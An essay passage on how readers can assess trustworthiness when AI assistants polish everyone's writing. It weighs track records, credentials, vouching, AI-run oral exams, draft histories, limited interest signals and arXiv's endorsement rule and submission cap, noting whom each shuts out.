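Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, describe a difficult choice for readers of social media. Some AI-assisted messages deserve less trust than readers would normally give them, but readers can seldom tell which. They risk being gullible if they keep trusting as before, but if they trust everything less, they are unjust to people whose messages deserved belief.

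The injustice is unlikely to affect everyone equally. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relies on self-reports, but if the pattern is real, suspicion of AI is creating new opportunities for testimonial injustice.

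Accurate detectors don't remove the dilemma, because AI-assisted messages can deserve full trust. The NeurIPS organisers acknowledged that they often couldn't tell authors who had used AI responsibly from those who hadn't. They decided that reviewers should not have to do the work of finding out, so they accepted the risk of rejecting some careful authors.

The man could avoid both extremes by discounting polish by the right amount. If half of each group uses an assistant, he would treat a polished writer as 39% likely to be an expert, not 63% or 30%. But he would have to apply that figure to every polished letter, so if Han had an assistant correct her English, he would give her the same 39% as a quack who had pasted his whole letter from an assistant.

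## What readers can use in place of style

The man with the irregular heartbeat could look for evidence an AI assistant can't generate, instead of judging the writing by its polish. He could look up Whitlock, phone Dunne or ask his own doctor whether she has heard of Han.

| Substitute | What it mainly shows | What an assistant can't supply | Cost | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Competence | Results that other people recorded | Years of work | Newcomers |
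| Credentials and affiliation | Competence | An entry in an official register | Training and fees | The self-taught and people who trained abroad |
| Vouching | Competence, sometimes honesty | A known person's reputation | The voucher's time and risk | People without contacts |
| Live questioning | Competence | Unaided answers on the spot | An examiner's time | Nervous speakers and some second-language speakers |
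| Evidence of the writing process | Effort, and so sincerity | Hours of the writer's own work | Privacy | People who dictate or draft on paper |
| A limited number of signals | Interest | An extra signal | Other chances given up | Few people, though some choose badly |

### Records, credentials and vouching

Employers on Freelancer.com gave past reviews more weight after the site introduced an AI tool that writes proposals for workers. Reviews have to come from clients, so an AI assistant can't supply them by describing satisfied clients in a proposal. The assistant may have helped with the work that earned the reviews, but an employer hiring for similar work needn't mind, because the worker will presumably have the same help again.

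Credentials are quick to check. If Whitlock says he is a doctor, the man can check the medical register in a few minutes. But Han may be registered only in Korea, which would make the check harder. Credentials are also poor evidence of sincerity, because a real cardiologist may have a remedy to sell.

Affiliation is weaker evidence than a licence because universities give email addresses to many people. Until January 2026, such an address was enough to post a first paper on arXiv. Jones (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told her that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

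An endorsement is informative only if endorsers sometimes refuse, because endorsing anybody who asks adds no evidence, just as the agreement of Goldman's followers adds none.

Readers may rely on vouching even when it takes almost no effort. The blog post *Academic economists are overcommitted* (2024) discusses a finding that job candidates got 25% more campus visits when well-known economists retweeted their papers. Most of these jobs attract 500 to 1,000 applicants and lead to only four to seven visits. The post attributes the effect to economists not having time to read the papers. Although the retweets influenced who was invited, the finding doesn't show that a retweet was a good guide to the candidate.

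People who know nobody in a field have trouble finding someone to vouch for them. *Open Letter* (2026) describes an independent researcher who objected to arXiv's endorsement rule, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. According to this account, which gives only one side, arXiv replied, "We cannot make exceptions".

### Live questioning

Students in a New York University course on AI products handed in thoughtful, well-written analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when their teachers questioned them in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe the oral exam they introduced in response. An AI voice asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three language models marked the transcript separately, read one another's reasoning and revised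 their marks. One model then produced the final grade. Over two terms, 73 students took the exam.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human examiners would have cost about $750 for the first class, whereas the AI marking cost about $10, plus a $99-a-month subscription for the voice. Beyond the subscription's allowance, a half-hour exam would cost about $3.40.

Whether the exam measured understanding is less certain. In the first class, the three models gave identical marks 29% of the time before comparing assessments and 74% afterwards, but agreement doesn't show that the marks were right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked that class. The instructor's marks were at first close to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the passages that the stricter models had cited, the instructor conceded most of the points. This check was informal, and the instructor already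 knew the students. Among students who answered a survey, 70% of the first class and 66% of the second thought the exam had tested their actual understanding.

Someone being questioned remotely can get answers from an AI assistant, so remote questioning is only as reliable as its supervision. The students had to record themselves on a webcam, partly to deter outside help. Predictable questions also make the questioning less reliable. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had told the AI examiner to choose one of eight cases at random, but it chose the same one in six of its first seven exams, so early students could have warned later ones. For the second class, they used ordinary software to pick the case at random.

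Most students found the exam more stressful than a written one (83% in the first class and 63% in the second), although some with anxiety-related accommodations said it was less stressful than their usual exams. One international student said the difficulty was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". The models also marked communication, as one of five criteria. A reader who replaces letters with interviews may therefore judge people by the way they talk. Han could do worse in an interview than in a letter, since an assistant can't correct her sentences as she speaks.

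The questioner also needs to know the subject. If the man telephoned Whitlock, a confident wrong answer might sound to him like a confident right one, so he would do better to take both letters to a pharmacist. The newsletter's editor, though, could have an AI interview each medical correspondent. Ipeirotis and Rizakos put the full cost at about 11 cents a minute, so a ten-minute interview would cost about a dollar. Writing a new exam took them four to eight hours. They think the method would also work for job interviews, and cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which AI interviewers did at least as well as human ones in hiring.

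### Evidence of how a text was written

A saved draft history can show how long someone worked on a text and what they changed. This is mostly evidence of effort, though a writer who finds and fixes a substantive mistake also shows some competence.

Freelancer.com provides some indirect evidence that such records could be useful. Longer editing of the AI tool's drafts was associated with more job offers there, and Cui and colleagues found that the workers who had tailored their proposals best before the tool arrived spent longer editing. If the site showed employers the editing time, they might choose better at first, but workers would soon learn to inflate it by leaving drafts open. A full record of changes is harder to fake, but a patient person can retype an assistant's draft with a few false starts, and a program could do the same.

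A writer can also describe how they used AI. Avasthi (2026) begins a blog post by disclosing that she ranted to Claude, had it organise her grievances into a draft, argued with it and revised whatever she disagreed with. This is much more informative than an "AI-assisted" label, but the reader has to take her word for it.

A record of drafts would seem absurd in a personal message. If Dunne wants to show he is sorry about the missed appointment, he can turn up with his car for the next one.

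### Two signals each

The American Economic Association's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market* describes how new academic economists can signal interest to employers. Every November, each registered candidate can choose up to two departments or other employers, and the association privately tells them that the candidate is especially interested. A candidate can use an assistant to write a hundred letters, each telling a department that it is her first choice, but she can still send only two signals.

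The signals show interest, not competence. Interest matters because a department can interview only a few people and wants to interview candidates who might accept an offer. Suppose 500 people apply to a department and 50 of them would really like to work there. If all 500 say they are keen, the department learns nothing from the claim, and the chance that any one applicant means it is still 10%. Suppose instead that 10 of the 50 send the department a signal, and so do 5 of the other 450. A signal then raises the chance of real interest to 10 in 15, or 67%. The absence of a signal lowers it only to 40 in 485, or 8%, so a candidate loses little with the departments she doesn't signal.

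When the scheme was new, Mankiw (2006) posted an explanation from someone who helped run it. That person wrote that the signals could be informative because each candidate had at most two, and that they would be most useful to students with no other reliable way to show interest in a particular place. The writer advised against sending them to departments like MIT or Princeton, which can usually assume that applicants are interested.

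In *Preference Signaling and Worker-Firm Matching*, Laschever and Weinstein found something similar among more than 400 applicants from one university. Firms filled some interview places by invitation and auctioned the rest, so applicants could show interest by bidding. The auction was valuable to less desirable firms, presumably because they couldn't assume that any applicant was interested.

The effect of such signals is hard to measure when candidates choose where to send them, because a candidate who signals to a department may suit it better anyway. Experiments on online labour markets avoid this problem by randomly choosing which employers can see a signal. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes two. In the first, workers could bid for one of three places at the top of an employer's list of applicants. Winning a place raised their chance of being hired by 40.8%. About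 four-fifths of that increase came from being at the top of the list, and the rest, roughly an 8% increase, came from employers knowing that the worker had paid. Employers who knew were also more likely to hire the same worker again, which suggests that the signal led to better matches.

The second experiment concerned workers' availability. Workers could already say for free how many hours they had to spare, but 88.6% said at least 30 a week, however busy they were. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) found in *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* that these statements had become uninformative. They tested an "available now" badge, which workers could rent for only about 30 cents a week. Employers who could see the badges signed slightly more contracts (about 2.6%) than those who couldn't.

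LaMontagne also reports that two years later, workers with badges were getting about 50% more invitations than those without. This is weak evidence that the badge helped, because the workers who rented one had been more in demand to begin with. A fee is also a greater burden for poorer workers, a problem the economists avoid by giving everyone two free signals. Freelancer.com limits applications but lets workers pay to submit more. In the period Cui and colleagues studied, free members could make 6 bids a month and those who paid $8.95 could make 100.

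### arXiv's cap

On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a limit that looks much like the economists' rule. Each submitter may send in up to two papers a month and have up to three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to be able to produce papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few who went well beyond that pace. Submissions then nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation.

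The monthly cap on arXiv submissions is meant to reduce volume, and it gives readers little information. A job candidate who sends a department a signal shows that she chose it over nearly all the others, but a paper on arXiv shows only that its submitter had not used up the month's allowance, and most submitters probably never do. Readers also can't see which papers someone held back.

The cap may work a little more like a signal for very prolific authors. Avasthi points out that rejected submissions count towards the total, so these authors have a reason to send their two best papers. But the blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

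Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. One month is too short a test of the cap, and the rise might have been larger without it.

The endorsement rule had not stopped the growth either, perhaps because authors who have already posted in a field don't need another endorsement there. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small proportion of authors who each submit many low-quality papers. The cap affects these authors, but it also holds back anyone who produces three good papers in a month. Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare, just when AI tools are letting researchers work faster.

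### What happens to unknown writers

The main objection to most of these substitutes is that they favour people who are already established. Suppose that 12 of the newsletter's 100 correspondents have public records showing that they are experts, and another 18 are experts without such records. If the editor prints only letters from people with records, she will exclude all the non-experts, but also 60% of the experts.

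Style used to give some of those 18 a chance. With the original figures, in which 80% of experts and 20% of others write polished letters, an unknown correspondent with a polished letter had about a 51% chance of being an expert. If everyone's letter is polished, that falls to 20%, which hurts unknown experts who write well. The same change helps unknown experts who write like Dunne, because the editor would have given an unpolished letter only a 6% chance of coming from an expert.

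Relying on records can also favour people who already have good ones. Freelancer.com uses workers' reputation scores to rank the proposals employers see, so workers with good reviews appear first and have more chances to earn new ones. Even the rented badge went mostly to workers who were already doing well. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift towards reputation may favour established workers over newcomers.

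Some evidence suggests that AI can help less prominent people in another way. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on authors' pedigrees, but they also found that researchers who adopted AI began citing work that was about four and a half months newer on average and no more highly cited than what they had cited before. An assistant may therefore help readers find unknown authors, though readers still have to decide whether to believe them.

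The objection is strongest against track records, affiliation and vouching, which newcomers often lack. A newcomer can still take an oral exam, send one of two free signals, or do a supervised trial job if somebody offers one. But these take more organising than checking a name, so a busy reader who gives up on style will probably judge by the name instead.

### Assistants that keep a writer's own style

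Another possible remedy is an assistant that leaves people's style alone. Van Nuenen asked current assistants to preserve the author's voice and found that they did it badly. A better one could learn from a writer's old letters. In the model of personalised assistants, this keeps writers different from one another, but a reader who judges testimony by its style needs differences that still correlate with expertise.

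If all the correspondents used an assistant that had learned only from their own letters, the writer of a polished letter would again have a 63% chance of being an expert, as before assistants. But an assistant that can learn Dunne's style could also learn a cardiologist's. If 30% of the non-experts who write unpolished prose gave it a cardiologist's letters to copy, the chance would fall to 44%. If three-quarters of them did, it would be back to 30%.

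A company could stop its assistant from copying the writing style of anyone but the account holder. But the man would have no way of knowing whether a letter came from that assistant or from one without this restriction.

Even when nobody cheats, a preserved style shows how someone used to write, not how much thought went into this letter. It could mislead people who know the writer well. If an apology from Dunne had his usual spelling mistakes, the man receiving it would probably assume Dunne had written it himself. The feature would also restore Han's habit of leaving out articles, so she would have good reason to turn it off.
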